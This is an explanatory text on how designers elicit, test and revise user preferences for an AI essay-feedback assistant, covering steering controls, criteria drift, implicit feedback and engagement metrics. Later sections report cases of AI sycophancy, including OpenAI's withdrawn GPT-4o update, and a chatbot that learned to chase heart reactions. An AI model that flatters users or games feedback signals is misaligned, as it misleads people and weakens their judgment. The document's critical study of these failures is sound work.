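Longer interviews don't necessarily solve this. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), a language model held one-hour interviews with 46 people, and the study examined how well the interviews predicted their decisions in 25 dilemmas involving values. It concludes that interviews elicit traits rather than "decision policies". Someone may accurately describe herself as direct, but the interviewer may still not know whether she would want a blunt comment on a particular paragraph. An assistant that must make such decisions should therefore ask about particular cases,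 and the designer should test it on cases that the interview didn't cover.

The designer should also leave time between the interview and the test. *PRISM-X* (2026) went back to 530 people who had given preference ratings in the earlier PRISM survey and asked them to judge several models, including one personalised using those ratings. Similarly, the designer could have the system interview a few dozen writers, predict which comments each will want on their next essay, and store the predictions without showing them to the writers. Once that essay is finished, each writer would choose between comments without seeing the interview transcript or summary. A second group could answer the same number of fixed questions, to show whether letting the model choose the questions made a difference.

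## Letting users steer the system and revise their criteria

Even a well-tested interview takes place before the writer has seen much of the assistant's work. Once the assistant starts commenting on her drafts, she can change a setting, read the next few comments, and change the setting again. With this repeated adjustment, called interactive steering, she doesn't have to describe comments she has never seen. But she bases each correction on a handful of comments, and the assistant has to apply it to all the later ones. Reading the comments may also change what she wants from them.

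### Six kinds of control

| Control | What the writer has to know | What feedback she sees | How a correction can spread too far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | How the model will read her words | The next comments | "Be blunt" also applies where she wanted tact |
| Example | A comment she would be glad to get | Comments that resemble it | The model copies its length and topic too |
| Critique | What is wrong with one comment | A rewritten comment | One complaint becomes a rule for every essay |
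| Slider | A quality and a direction | The same comment at several settings | Other qualities change along with it |
| Editable scoring rule | Which qualities matter, and how much | A score for each quality | A new weight reorders every set of comments |
| Activation control | What the control was built to change | Comments at several strengths | It changes qualities that nobody chose |

Writing instructions takes a lot of foresight. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people with experience of using language models as evaluators try to correct a model's scores by chatting with it. Each person worked on essays, résumés, patients or products. After every message, a prototype rewrote the scoring prompt and rescored all the records. One person wanted to change a few scores, "but the LLM re-scored everything". Another expected a broad change, but it affected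 very few candidates. A third got a different spread of scores even though the prompt hadn't changed.

Because outputs can vary like this, the writer can't judge an edit by comparing one comment from before it with one from after. If she changes "be encouraging" to "be blunt" and the next comment is harsher, it might have been harsher even without the edit. The designer should show her several comments on the same paragraphs under each instruction.

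Giving an example saves her from having to describe what she wants. She can paste in a comment from an old teacher and ask for more like it. But if that comment is 30 words long and about structure, the example doesn't show whether she admired its length, its subject or its tone. A second example that differs only in tone would help. When she gives a critique, such as "don't call this paragraph strong when it has no evidence", she knows exactly what annoyed her, but the system has to infer how widely the complaint applies. The interface can let her choose whether it applies to this comment, this essay or every essay.

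A slider may swap one instruction for another, or it may change a weight in a scoring rule. Suppose the assistant drafts several comments, rates each from 1 to 5 for gentleness and for specificity, and shows the writer the one with the highest weighted average. With equal weights, a gentle but vague comment rated 5 for gentleness and 2 for specificity scores 3.5, and beats a blunter, more precise one rated 2 and 4, which scores 3.0. If she moves the slider until specificity counts for 70%, the scores become 2.9 and 3.4, and the blunter comment wins. She moved it because of a vague comment on her argument, but the new weights also apply to comments on the paragraph about her father's illness. An editable scoring rule would show her the weights and let her make an exception for that paragraph, but she would have more to read and could make more mistakes.

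Activation steering changes the model's internal calculations and leaves its instructions alone. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, known as activations. In a common version of the method, the developer runs the model on a set of blunt comments and a set of gentle ones, averages the activations for each set at one layer, and subtracts the gentle average from the blunt one. The result is a direction, v. While the model writes a new comment, the software adds a multiple of v to the activations h at that layer:

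h′ = h + αv

The writer's slider sets α. Zero leaves the model unchanged, positive values push it towards bluntness, and negative values towards gentleness. In a toy version with two numbers, blunt comments might average (0.8, 0.2) and gentle ones (0.2, 0.6), so v, the difference, is (0.6, −0.4). If the first number tracks harshness and the second tracks length, turning up the bluntness also shortens the comments, because the blunt examples happened to be shorter.

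A real model has thousands of numbers in each layer and no such labels. Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) object in *Let Me Clarify* that methods based on activations make it unclear how users' input affects the result. The designer has to work out the effect by comparing comments at several settings, and should also check things that ought to stay the same, such as whether the assistant still reports a factual error. Very large values of α can also make the text incoherent. The method needs access to the model's internals, which people who use a model through a company's website normally don't have.

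### Grading outputs while the system writes the checks

Whichever control she uses, the writer needs some standard for deciding whether a change was an improvement. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, built a tool called EvalGen that lets people work out their standards as they grade. It works like this:

1. The user supplies a prompt and a set of outputs. GPT-4 reads the prompt and suggests criteria in plain language, such as a limit on length. The user edits them, deletes some and adds others.

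2. For each criterion, GPT-4 writes several candidate checks. A check is either a short Python program or a question for another language model, and it passes or fails each output.

3. While the candidates run, the user grades outputs as good or bad.

4. EvalGen keeps the check for each criterion that best matches the user's grades.

5. A report card shows the checks' coverage, which is the share of bad outputs they fail, and their false failure rate, which is the share of good outputs they fail.

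The user can also grade some outputs before seeing any criteria.

Users give each output a single grade, so EvalGen treats an approved output as meeting every criterion. If the essayist approved a helpful comment that opened with a compliment, her grade would count against any check that flags opening compliments, even if she still didn't want them. Four of the nine people who tried EvalGen asked to grade each criterion separately.

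Shankar and colleagues first tested EvalGen on two sets of outputs that they had graded themselves, giving it 16 of the grades for each set. Having a person choose the criteria helped with product descriptions, where EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad outputs and nine checks from a fully automatic tool caught 49%. Both sets of checks wrongly failed 39% of the good outputs. It didn't help with summaries of medical calls, where the two tools did equally well and both missed two-thirds of the bad outputs.

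The nine participants in the user study had all built products with language models. They had up to 40 minutes to check a model that picked out up to three well-known people, organisations or other entities from each of 100 tweets and described them, and they thought aloud as they worked. Six began with the suggested criteria, one wrote a criterion before asking for suggestions, and two graded outputs first. When Shankar and colleagues asked participants whether the finished checks matched their grades, the answers ranged from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale.

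### How standards changed during grading

One reason for the low ratings was that people needed criteria to grade the outputs but were still working out those criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting changes criteria drift, and saw two kinds, both in the same five people.

People sometimes wanted a new criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and sometimes reinterpreted a criterion they already had. For example, two participants had a criterion that the entities should be proper nouns, and at first failed any output that contained an exception. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both decided that only most of the entities had to be proper nouns. Another participant began to wonder whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained only "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

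People could also apply different standards to criteria worded the same way. All nine people had a criterion against hashtags. One didn't want Nike extracted from "#Nike" at all, while another wanted the name without the symbol. Both got a check for the "#" character, which matched the second person's grades but not the first's.

One participant twice graded an output as bad to match earlier grades, without believing it was bad. This is understandable, since it treats like cases alike and avoids revisiting finished work. Shankar and colleagues suggest that such consistency may be good labelling practice but is bad for finding out what the person wants. Suppose the essayist has rejected three comments for opening with praise. The fourth also opens with praise, but she finds it useful. If she rejects it for consistency, the system gets stronger evidence for a rule she has just begun to doubt.

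The designer can make it easier for users to change their minds. When the essayist edits a criterion, the system should show her the affected comments again and let her regrade them. Several EvalGen users went back to change their grades and were glad they could. The system should also record which version of the criterion applied when she gave each grade, so that nobody later mistakes a change of standard for carelessness.

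Shankar and colleagues doubt that people's criteria would have settled with more time, because the criteria were adapting to the outputs. Their study can't establish this, since participants used the tool for at most 40 minutes and only three reopened it for a second round. The essayist's criteria might settle after a month of comments, then change again when the developer replaces the model and the assistant makes different mistakes.

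### Whether outputs reveal standards or create them

Criteria drift fits both accounts of preference introduced earlier. On the reporting account, the participants already had a standard for hashtags but couldn't state it until they saw a hashtag in an output. On the construction account, they formed the standard by looking at the sample of outputs. If the reporting account is right, the designer should show people plenty of outputs and trust the criteria they end up with. But if people construct their standards from the outputs they see, whoever picks the sample partly determines those criteria.

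In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) collected people's criteria before and after they saw models' answers. The participants were five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and ten people who had been helped by a dietitian or tutor. Each person read three prompts, such as a request for advice on losing weight. For each prompt, they spent about 10 minutes writing criteria for a good answer, then about 15 minutes reading three models' answers and adding or revising criteria. Five language models also wrote criteria at both stages.

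Some of the changes seem to come from standards the dietitians already held. After reading an answer that recommended certain diets, one dietitian added that answers should not include the paleo diet or carb cycling. Her objection presumably came from her training, and reading the answer reminded her to write it down. Other changes are harder to interpret. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand until they had seen some answers, and then wrote an average of 4.2 each. After reading an answer that opened by calling a product a poor choice, one dietitian wrote that answers should give this verdict right away. She may always have wanted that, or she may have decided she wanted it because she liked that answer's layout.

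In the second stage, the criteria from experts, other users and language models also grew more alike, often around features of the answers they had just read. Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of this is genuine drift and how much resembles overfitting, where a statistical model fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. Their study can't separate the two, because everyone in a given field saw the same answers. It also had no comparison group that spent the extra 15 minutes without answers to read, so some of the new criteria may have come from having more time to think.

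### A test with two samples

A designer could distinguish between the explanations by showing people different samples. Suppose she randomly assigns writers to two groups and asks everyone to write down what makes a comment good. One group then grades 20 comments in which the usual fault is empty praise. The other grades 20 comments on the same essays in which the usual fault is nitpicking about commas. Finally, both groups grade the same 20 new comments, ten with each fault, in random order.

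For each writer, the designer subtracts the percentage of nitpicking comments the writer rejected from the percentage of empty-praise comments the writer rejected. This removes differences in overall strictness. If samples only reveal standards that writers already have, the new comments should reveal any that the first sample didn't, and the two groups should get similar results. If samples create standards, each group should be stricter about the fault it saw first. For example, the group that saw empty praise first might reject 70% of the empty praise and 40% of the nitpicking, a difference of 30 points, while the other group rejects 50% and 60%, a difference of −10.

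That 40-point gap would show that the sample affected people's judgments, but the sample could have done this by teaching them what to notice. The first group might have learned to spot empty praise while disliking it no more than the second group does. The designer can reduce this problem by highlighting every compliment and every remark about punctuation in the new comments for both groups. A third group that spends the same time thinking about comments without seeing any would show whether one sample or both had shifted people's standards. Repeating the final grading a week later with fresh comments would show whether the shift lasted.

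The test needs many more people than the studies of drift had. Each writer contributes a single difference, however many comments she grades. The designer would need about 64 writers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of half a standard deviation at the usual 5% significance level. The answer may also vary by criterion. A writer probably doesn't need a sample to object to false statements, but she may well get her idea of the right length from whatever she has been reading.

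### Tools for editing scoring rules

Attune, the tool that Chopra and colleagues designed after watching those 12 people, derives its criteria from the records themselves. A language model compares about a quarter of all possible pairs of records and gives reasons for each verdict. The software condenses the reasons into a list of criteria and looks for scores that contradict as few verdicts as possible. When a user drags a record to a new score, the software keeps that score fixed and recalculates the others around it. In one example, a clinician moves a patient with breathing trouble up the severity scale, and two more patients with the same problem move up too. Spreading the correction this way works well if the three patients are alike, and Attune lists the changed scores so that the clinician can check.

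To test the tool, Chopra and colleagues simulated feedback on three sets of records that experts had already scored. They gave the same feedback to Attune and to GEPA, a program that improves prompts automatically. The figures are the shares of records that got exactly the expert's score:

| Records | Method | No feedback | One example per score | Written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 patients | Prompt | 36% | 46% | 78% |
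| | Attune | 60% | 63% | 86% |
| 500 essays | Prompt | 12% | 31% | 41% |
| | Attune | 18% | 43% | 58% |
| 500 products | Prompt | 54% | 54% | 56% |
| | Attune | 56% | 57% | 62% |

Attune was ahead of the prompt throughout, but not always because it was easier to steer. For the patients, it led by 24 points before any feedback, and examples then improved it by only three points, compared with ten for the prompt. The essays are better evidence for its controls, because examples raised Attune's accuracy by 25 points and the prompt's by 19, and rules raised them by 40 and 29, respectively. The experts' scores stayed fixed, so the test shows how well each method reaches a known standard, but not how well it would serve someone whose standard is changing.

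Eight specialists in healthcare, law, education and AI evaluation then used Attune, with no comparison group. On average, they rated both the quality of the scores and their sense of control at 4 out of 5. They checked the criteria near the start and, unlike EvalGen's users, rarely went back to change them. The criteria drawn from the records may have covered what they would otherwise have discovered one at a time, or the ready-made list may have discouraged them from looking further. Some added a criterion, saw that no record met it, and took this as a sign that Attune's list was complete. But a criterion can matter even if nothing in the sample meets it. For example, if none of the first 50 comments mocks the essayist, a rule against mockery will look unnecessary, even though a later comment may break it.

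The tool closest to the running example is *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026), which gives feedback on writing. The user fills in a rubric, a table with a row for each criterion and a column for each level of quality, and gives each criterion a weight. A language model then scores a draft against the rubric. The user can click to see why the draft got a certain level and not a higher one, or to get a revision that would reach the higher level. The user's rubric is also scored against a second rubric, for example on whether its levels are clearly distinct.

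Bai and colleagues had 48 people revise essays with general written feedback, a rubric they could only read, or iRULER. A language model scored the essays using the rubric, and they improved by 16.2, 23.8 and 30.8 points out of 100, respectively. The difference between iRULER and the read-only rubric was not significant on this measure, but it was when a model judged the essays without the rubric. Two writing tutors scored half of the essays without knowing which feedback each writer had received, and their total scores agreed closely with those from the model that used the rubric. This is decent evidence that explained, criterion-by-criterion feedback helps people revise. But participants couldn't edit the rubric in this experiment, so it doesn't show what happens when people set their own standards.

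Another 36 people wrote rubrics from scratch. Those with iRULER got higher scores (86.3, compared with 79.7 for a read-only rubric and 78.4 for general feedback). But a language model gave these scores, using the same standards that iRULER had coached people to meet, and no human rater checked them. iRULER's users did not report a significantly greater sense of control in either experiment, although Bai and colleagues claim in their introduction that users found it more controllable.

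Only six people wrote a rubric, used it on a text and then revised it. They averaged 1.9 rounds of revision. One noticed that a criterion called "organization" also measured grammar, and narrowed it. Another said that judging the rubric and the essay at the same time "felt like my brain was splitting in two". The essayist may have the same trouble if she has to revise her essay, grade the comments on it and edit the rule behind them in one sitting. She could grade the comments as she reads them and edit the rule after finishing the essay.

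### Turning "be blunt" into a usable rule

Holter and colleagues call a description "soft" if it has several valid interpretations. For example, "be blunt" could mean leaving out praise, using short sentences, starting with the worst problem, or being rude. In a study with 62 participants, they collected interpretations and softness ratings for 50 descriptions of school essays. Descriptions with more distinct interpretations tended to get higher softness ratings (a correlation of 0.73), although the two people who sorted the interpretations often disagreed about which ones were the same.

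Participants also rated the softness of descriptions as they were gradually clarified in a dialogue. Steady clarification lowered softness by 1.94 points on a five-point scale. In dialogues where a later statement contradicted an earlier one, softness fell from 3.02 to 2.00 and then rose to 3.53. More detail therefore doesn't always make a rule clearer. For example, "Be blunt, but don't discourage me" may leave the assistant with more to guess than "be blunt" did.

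AttriFy, the tool that Holter and colleagues built on this idea, has a language model generate ten interpretations of a description of a quality and measures how much they differ. If they differ widely, it asks the user a question. Otherwise, it proposes a small program to measure the quality and explains what the program would calculate. The explanation is important because a program named after creativity might only count something simple, and a check for bluntness might only look for the word "perhaps".

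Suppose the essayist revises her rule over three rounds. In the first, the rule is "Be blunt", and the assistant writes eight comments on an old essay. She accepts "Your ending contradicts your second paragraph" and "Paragraph four repeats paragraph three". She rejects "This ending is lazy" and "You clearly ran out of ideas". The comments she accepted are about the text and the ones she rejected are about her, so she replaces "Be blunt", which the assistant had to interpret, with "Say what is wrong and where. Don't comment on my effort or talent."

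She uses a different essay in the second round so that she doesn't fit the rule to one draft. The assistant now makes 19 comments, mostly about commas, and the serious one, about a claim with no evidence, comes fourteenth. She adds "Give me up to three problems, starting with the most serious." She writes "up to" because an assistant that must find three problems may invent one. But when she previews the change, the assistant no longer mentions that she misspelled the editor's name. She wanted fewer comments about commas but still needs to hear about errors like this, so she asks for misspelled names and factual errors in a separate list of any length.

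In the third round, the essay includes the paragraph about her father's illness, and the assistant's top comment is that it interrupts the argument. She types "Don't comment on personal passages." The preview applies this to her two earlier essays as well and shows that it would remove most of the comments she had accepted, because she writes mostly personal essays. She narrows it to passages that she marks herself. The rule now reads:

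> Say what is wrong and where. Don't comment on my effort or talent. Give me up to three problems, starting with the most serious. List misspelled names and factual errors separately. Don't comment on passages I have marked as private.

The next step is to test the rule on comments that weren't used to write it. Suppose the designer generates 20 comments on a fourth essay, using several instructions so that some comments are likely to be bad. The essayist grades them without seeing which ones her rule would block. The rule would block six of the eight she rejects and three of the 12 she wants to keep. In EvalGen's terms, its coverage is 75% and its false failure rate is 25%. These figures are rough because there are so few comments. If the rule blocked one more or one fewer of the eight, coverage would change by 12.5 percentage points.

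The three good comments that the rule would block are the most useful to review, because either the rule is too broad or her standard may have changed again since she wrote it. If the screen shows her the rule next to those comments, she may change her grades to match it, as the EvalGen participant did with earlier grades. She should grade them again a few days later without seeing the rule, and only then decide whether to change the rule.

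## Reading preferences from ratings and behaviour during use

Most of the time, the essayist will just use the assistant; she won't grade 20 comments for every essay and regrade some of them days later. The software can record which comments she opens, what she changes in her draft and whether she comes back the next day. Researchers call this implicit feedback because nobody asked her for it. A thumbs-up is more deliberate, but it takes her only a moment and leaves out her reason.

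### What a click or an edit could mean

| What the software records | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| She gives a comment a thumbs-up | It was useful | It praised her |
| She edits the passage it was about | She agreed with it | She was going to rewrite that passage anyway |
| She asks for a new comment on the same passage | The first one was bad | It was right, and she hoped for a kinder one |
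| She copies the comment | She plans to use it | She is sending it to a friend to complain |
| She comes back the next day | She is satisfied | She has a deadline and no other reader |
| She reports in a survey a month later that she is satisfied | The comments helped | An editor took the essay for other reasons |

An experiment can rule out some of these explanations. If the software withholds a random half of its comments, the designer can compare how often the writer revises passages with and without a comment. If she revises 50% of the passages that got a comment and 30% of those whose comments were withheld, the comments raised her revision rate by 20 percentage points. She may still have made some of those changes only to stop the comments. A log of accepted suggestions can't establish why people accepted them, as Hegemann and colleagues point out.

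What people type next is also evidence. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 real conversations with language models, and found that more than half of the messages late in long conversations contained feedback on the model's answers. Using such feedback to improve a model gave mixed results. "No, I meant the ending" could follow a careless comment or a vague request, and a developer who treats it as a complaint about the comment will sometimes be wrong. (Users who deliberately rewrite an instruction or a scoring rule leave less room for doubt.)

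### Why developers use these signals anyway

Behavioural data cost little to collect, and they come from people doing their own work. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* how Meta trained a reward model on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that people gave to its chatbot. They argue that paid annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not share the priorities of the product's users.

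Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. At that rate, an essayist who receives 500 comments in a year would probably give none, so a designer can't learn much about her from hearts. They are far more informative about a large population. In a live test that randomly assigned people to different versions of the model, Meta got a 28% rise in hearts. If a million messages brought in about 1,000 hearts, that rise would add 280, nearly six times the standard error of the difference if the reactions are independent. The reward model's average score was also a good forecast of the change in hearts once people used a new version, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten earlier versions of the chatbot.

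Behaviour can also reveal when people don't mean what they say. The essayist might tell an interviewer that she wants blunt comments, then spend a month opening every gentle one and leaving the blunt ones unread. Saying she wants bluntness is easier than reading a blunt comment. Her behaviour is a good reason to doubt what she said, although she may be saving the blunt comments for a day when she can face them.

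Hearts are a narrow measure, though. People often used them to end a conversation warmly, and hearts clustered in topics such as personal writing and bonding with the AI. In the training data, any message without a heart counted as a zero, so if the essayist returned to her draft without leaving one, a comment that helped her would count the same as a useless one. When Han and colleagues gave hearts more weight in training, the model became more "bubbly" and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When they gave hearts too much weight, it learned to close with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

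Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were correlated with continued use. People whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, which would raise a 50% chance of staying to about 52%. The link is small, and it doesn't show that whatever earned the hearts made people stay, since people who already like a chatbot may both give more hearts and keep using it. Choosing hearts for this reason also assumes that people come back to things that are good for them.

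### One person with two sets of preferences

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, question that assumption with the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping the host will take it away.

Their model gives each person an impulsive side and a considered side. The version here uses comments in place of posts or videos. Each comment is worth v to the writer's considered side for as long as she still has a use for comments, and by reading it she gives up W, the value of what she could be doing instead. After each comment, she still has a use for another with probability q. The comment also tempts her to go straight on to the next one with probability p, whether or not she has any use for it.

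On average she reads 1/(1 − q) comments while they are still useful to her, and gains v − W from each. She then reads another p/(1 − p) because she can't stop, and loses W on each. So:

comments read = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, her considered side keeps her away altogether. With invented values of v = 2 and W = 1, four versions of the assistant compare as follows:

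| Version | p | q | Comments read | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| More tempting | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 1 |
| Useful for longer | 0 | 2/3 | 3 | 3 |
| As tempting as she will tolerate | 2/3 | 1/2 | 4 | 0 |

The designer could get the second version by ending each comment with "and wait till you see what I liked about the next paragraph". The writer then reads 50% more comments and gets half the benefit. The third version increases the writer's reading by the same amount but also increases the benefit. A designer who sees only the number of comments read can't tell the two versions apart, even if she only wants to help. If she keeps making the comments more tempting, reading keeps rising until the benefit reaches zero. After one more step the writer quits, which the designer couldn't have predicted from the earlier figures.

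More temptation isn't always bad in this model. If warmth raised p to 1/2 and also made each comment worth 3 to the writer, she would read three comments and gain 3, more than with the original. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to the difference between chips and salad, since a host can safely refill the salad bowl.

The model assumes that the considered side's preferences are the person's real ones. Whether those preferences deserve priority is a separate question. The model also assumes that people foresee how tempted they will be and stay away when a visit isn't worth it. If they do, return visits are better evidence of benefit than long sessions.

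*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that people who keep using a system enjoy it. Its randomised trials with 3,534 people used activation steering to vary how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. Over four weeks, how much people wanted to continue diverged from how pleasant or engaging they found the chatbot, and the conversations brought no discernible psychological or social benefit. A tool for commenting on essays is a different product, but the writer could also keep returning to an assistant she no longer enjoys much.

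### Ranking a feed by engagement

Social media companies have relied on behaviour for years. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the tweets this produced with what people said they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users to install a browser extension, which collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked for each person by predicting what they would engage with, and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets shuffled together and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

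Overall, participants rated the algorithm's picks slightly higher than the tweets in the chronological set, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political picks 0.18 lower than the chronological set's political tweets. The algorithm also favoured tweets that expressed anger (0.47) and hostility to the other political side (0.24). Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with this algorithm than with the chronological feed.

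Milli and colleagues conclude that the algorithm does not cater to stated preferences. That is a fair reading of the result for political tweets, but the result for tweets in general is closer to even, with a small advantage for the algorithm. The audit shows that a ranking can do acceptably on average but worse on one kind of content, not that engagement is worthless as a signal. A designer who looked only at the average would miss this weakness. For an assistant, the weakness might be in comments on the passages the writer cares about most.

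Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's 20 or so tweets by that person's answers about what they wanted to see. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People asked what they want can still ask for what flatters them, although with so few tweets, there may not have been many civil ones from the other side to include.

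### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with people and flattered them too much. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fuller of the company's two accounts. The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

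The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI says that this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. The update also made other changes, including to the model's memory of users and the freshness of its data. OpenAI's early assessment is that each change may have contributed to the sycophancy, and it believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It published no comparison of the model trained with and without the ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from them.

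The account is more informative about how the company decided to release the model. The automated tests looked good, and the small number of people who tried the update in a live trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy to settle the matter, and it released the update based on the users' responses, which it now calls the wrong decision. The trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. All three would favour flattery if people enjoy it, and using three measures instead of one doesn't help much if they share a bias. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

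*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found a related pattern in user feedback on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Conversations that might weaken people's control over their own lives in ways they would regret were a small share of the total, but they got more thumbs-up ratings than usual. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that short-term ratings may be a poor guide to what people want, or that people may really want to defer to an assistant.

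### What flattering answers do to the people who like them

Experiments can separate the effect of flattery from the traits of people who seek it out. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments, with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, participants imagined being someone in a quarrel taken from an online forum, whose members had judged that person to be in the wrong. They then read an answer that either affirmed the person's actions or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns.

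After the live chat, people who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologise or put things right. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels. Yet people trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. In the 2025 preprint of the same article, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, participants rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, both in the live chat and in the one imagined-quarrel experiment the preprint covers.

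One of the experiments also varied whether the answer sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. The tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. This suggests that the harm comes from telling people they are right rather than from being nice to them, so the designer's assistant might be able to point out the flaw in the essayist's argument kindly. However, the evidence is about quarrels, and people were asked straight afterwards what they would do.

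In the imagined quarrels, the answers that didn't flatter people told them they were wrong, so the gap could partly reflect the effect of being challenged. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by comparing a flattering chatbot with a neutral one that took no side. In its largest study, of 1,364 people, most participants discussed personal matters with an assigned chatbot every other day for three weeks. After each session, those with the flattering chatbot felt better and more understood, and found the conversation more helpful. Over the three weeks, however, they reported less satisfaction with their dealings with other people, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70 for the neutral group. The difference is small, and the researchers had preregistered the measure as exploratory. The two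 groups spent about the same amount of time with others.

In another of their studies, 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. Those who chose a version that challenged them were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. A single rating would mix these reasons together. The essayist's designer could instead ask both "Did you like this comment?" and "Did it tell you anything you hadn't noticed?"

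### Asking again later

Delaying a rating may not correct for flattery that feels good at the time. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants kept rating the flattering chatbot highly for three weeks and felt more understood by it as time passed, so asking them the same question later would not have revealed a problem. A delayed rating is most useful when the person has learned something in the meantime.

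*RLHS* (2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, tested this with purchases. People consulted an AI assistant, decided whether to buy, and rated their satisfaction. They then found out how the decision would turn out and rated their satisfaction again. With a model trained on immediate feedback, satisfaction fell sharply from an initial average of 3.74. A model trained on feedback that took outcomes into account scored marginally lower than the other model at first but significantly higher in hindsight. A purchase is an unusually clean test because the buyer soon finds out whether the advice was true.

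The essayist gets such news when an editor replies. The assistant could then show her its comments again and ask which helped and what it should have caught. Her answer will be better informed than her thumbs-up was, but the editor's decision will also influence it. If the editor rejects the essay because the magazine has just run one on the same subject, she may blame comments that were good. It would help to ask about particular comments before asking how satisfied she is.

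Delayed surveys also miss people who have left. Suppose that 60 of 100 writers are satisfied, and that half of them answer the survey but only a quarter of the other 40 do. The designer gets 30 satisfied replies and 10 dissatisfied ones, and concludes that 75% of writers are satisfied. She can reduce this error by also contacting a random sample of those who stopped using the assistant.

### A questionnaire about values

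Satisfaction is a vague thing to ask about, and until recently researchers who wanted to know whether people thought an AI system shared their values mostly wrote their own questions. In 2026, Hegemann and colleagues published the Perceived Value Alignment Scale, which has 13 statements and a short form with six. People respond to each statement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Value understanding is whether the system seems to grasp what matters to the person, and value manifestation is whether its actions reflect it. The manifestation statements are all complaints, so each answer x counts as 6 − x. Here is the short form with invented answers from the essayist:

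| Part | Statement | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifestation | The assistant prefers a different outcome than I do in this context. | 4 | 2 |
| Manifestation | I reject the assistant's preferred action. | 3 | 3 |
| Manifestation | The assistant led me away from what I wanted. | 4 | 2 |
| Understanding | The assistant understands how its actions affect me. | 5 | 5 |
| Understanding | The assistant understands the world around us. | 4 | 4 |
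| Understanding | The assistant knows why I prefer a certain action. | 4 | 4 |

She averages 2.3 for manifestation and 4.3 for understanding, or 3.3 overall. The separate scores are more useful than the overall average because they show that the writer feels understood by the assistant even though it isn't doing what she wants.

To build the scale, Hegemann and colleagues collected 1,429 statements from earlier questionnaires and cut them to 274, then to 106 after seven experts rated them for relevance. About 600 people watched or read about an AI system, such as a self-driving car or a travel planner, and responded to all 106 statements. Hegemann and colleagues kept the statements that clustered most clearly into two groups, manifestation and understanding, and confirmed the grouping with new participants. Answers within each group were highly consistent (0.91 for manifestation and 0.89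 for understanding, where 1 is the maximum).

The scale also detected expected differences between systems. One travel planner arranged a budget trip to London, England, as requested, while another chose London, Ontario, and ignored the budget. The first scored almost one standard deviation higher on manifestation and about half a standard deviation higher on understanding. A careful car scored 0.8 higher than a risky one on manifestation but only 0.24 higher on understanding, and the difference in understanding was no longer significant on the short form.

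Participants in these tests were from the US and the UK and responded to short scenarios, so nobody yet knows how the scale performs with people who have used a system for months. The scale also has no norms, so the essayist's 3.3 means little by itself, though a designer can compare it with her score for another version of the assistant. Hegemann and colleagues did not have people take the scale twice, reasoning that perceived alignment should change with experience. That is reasonable, but it means we don't know how much a score varies when nothing has changed. Another weakness is that every manifestation statement is negative and every understanding statement is positive, so the two groups may partly reflect how people respond to negative and positive wording.

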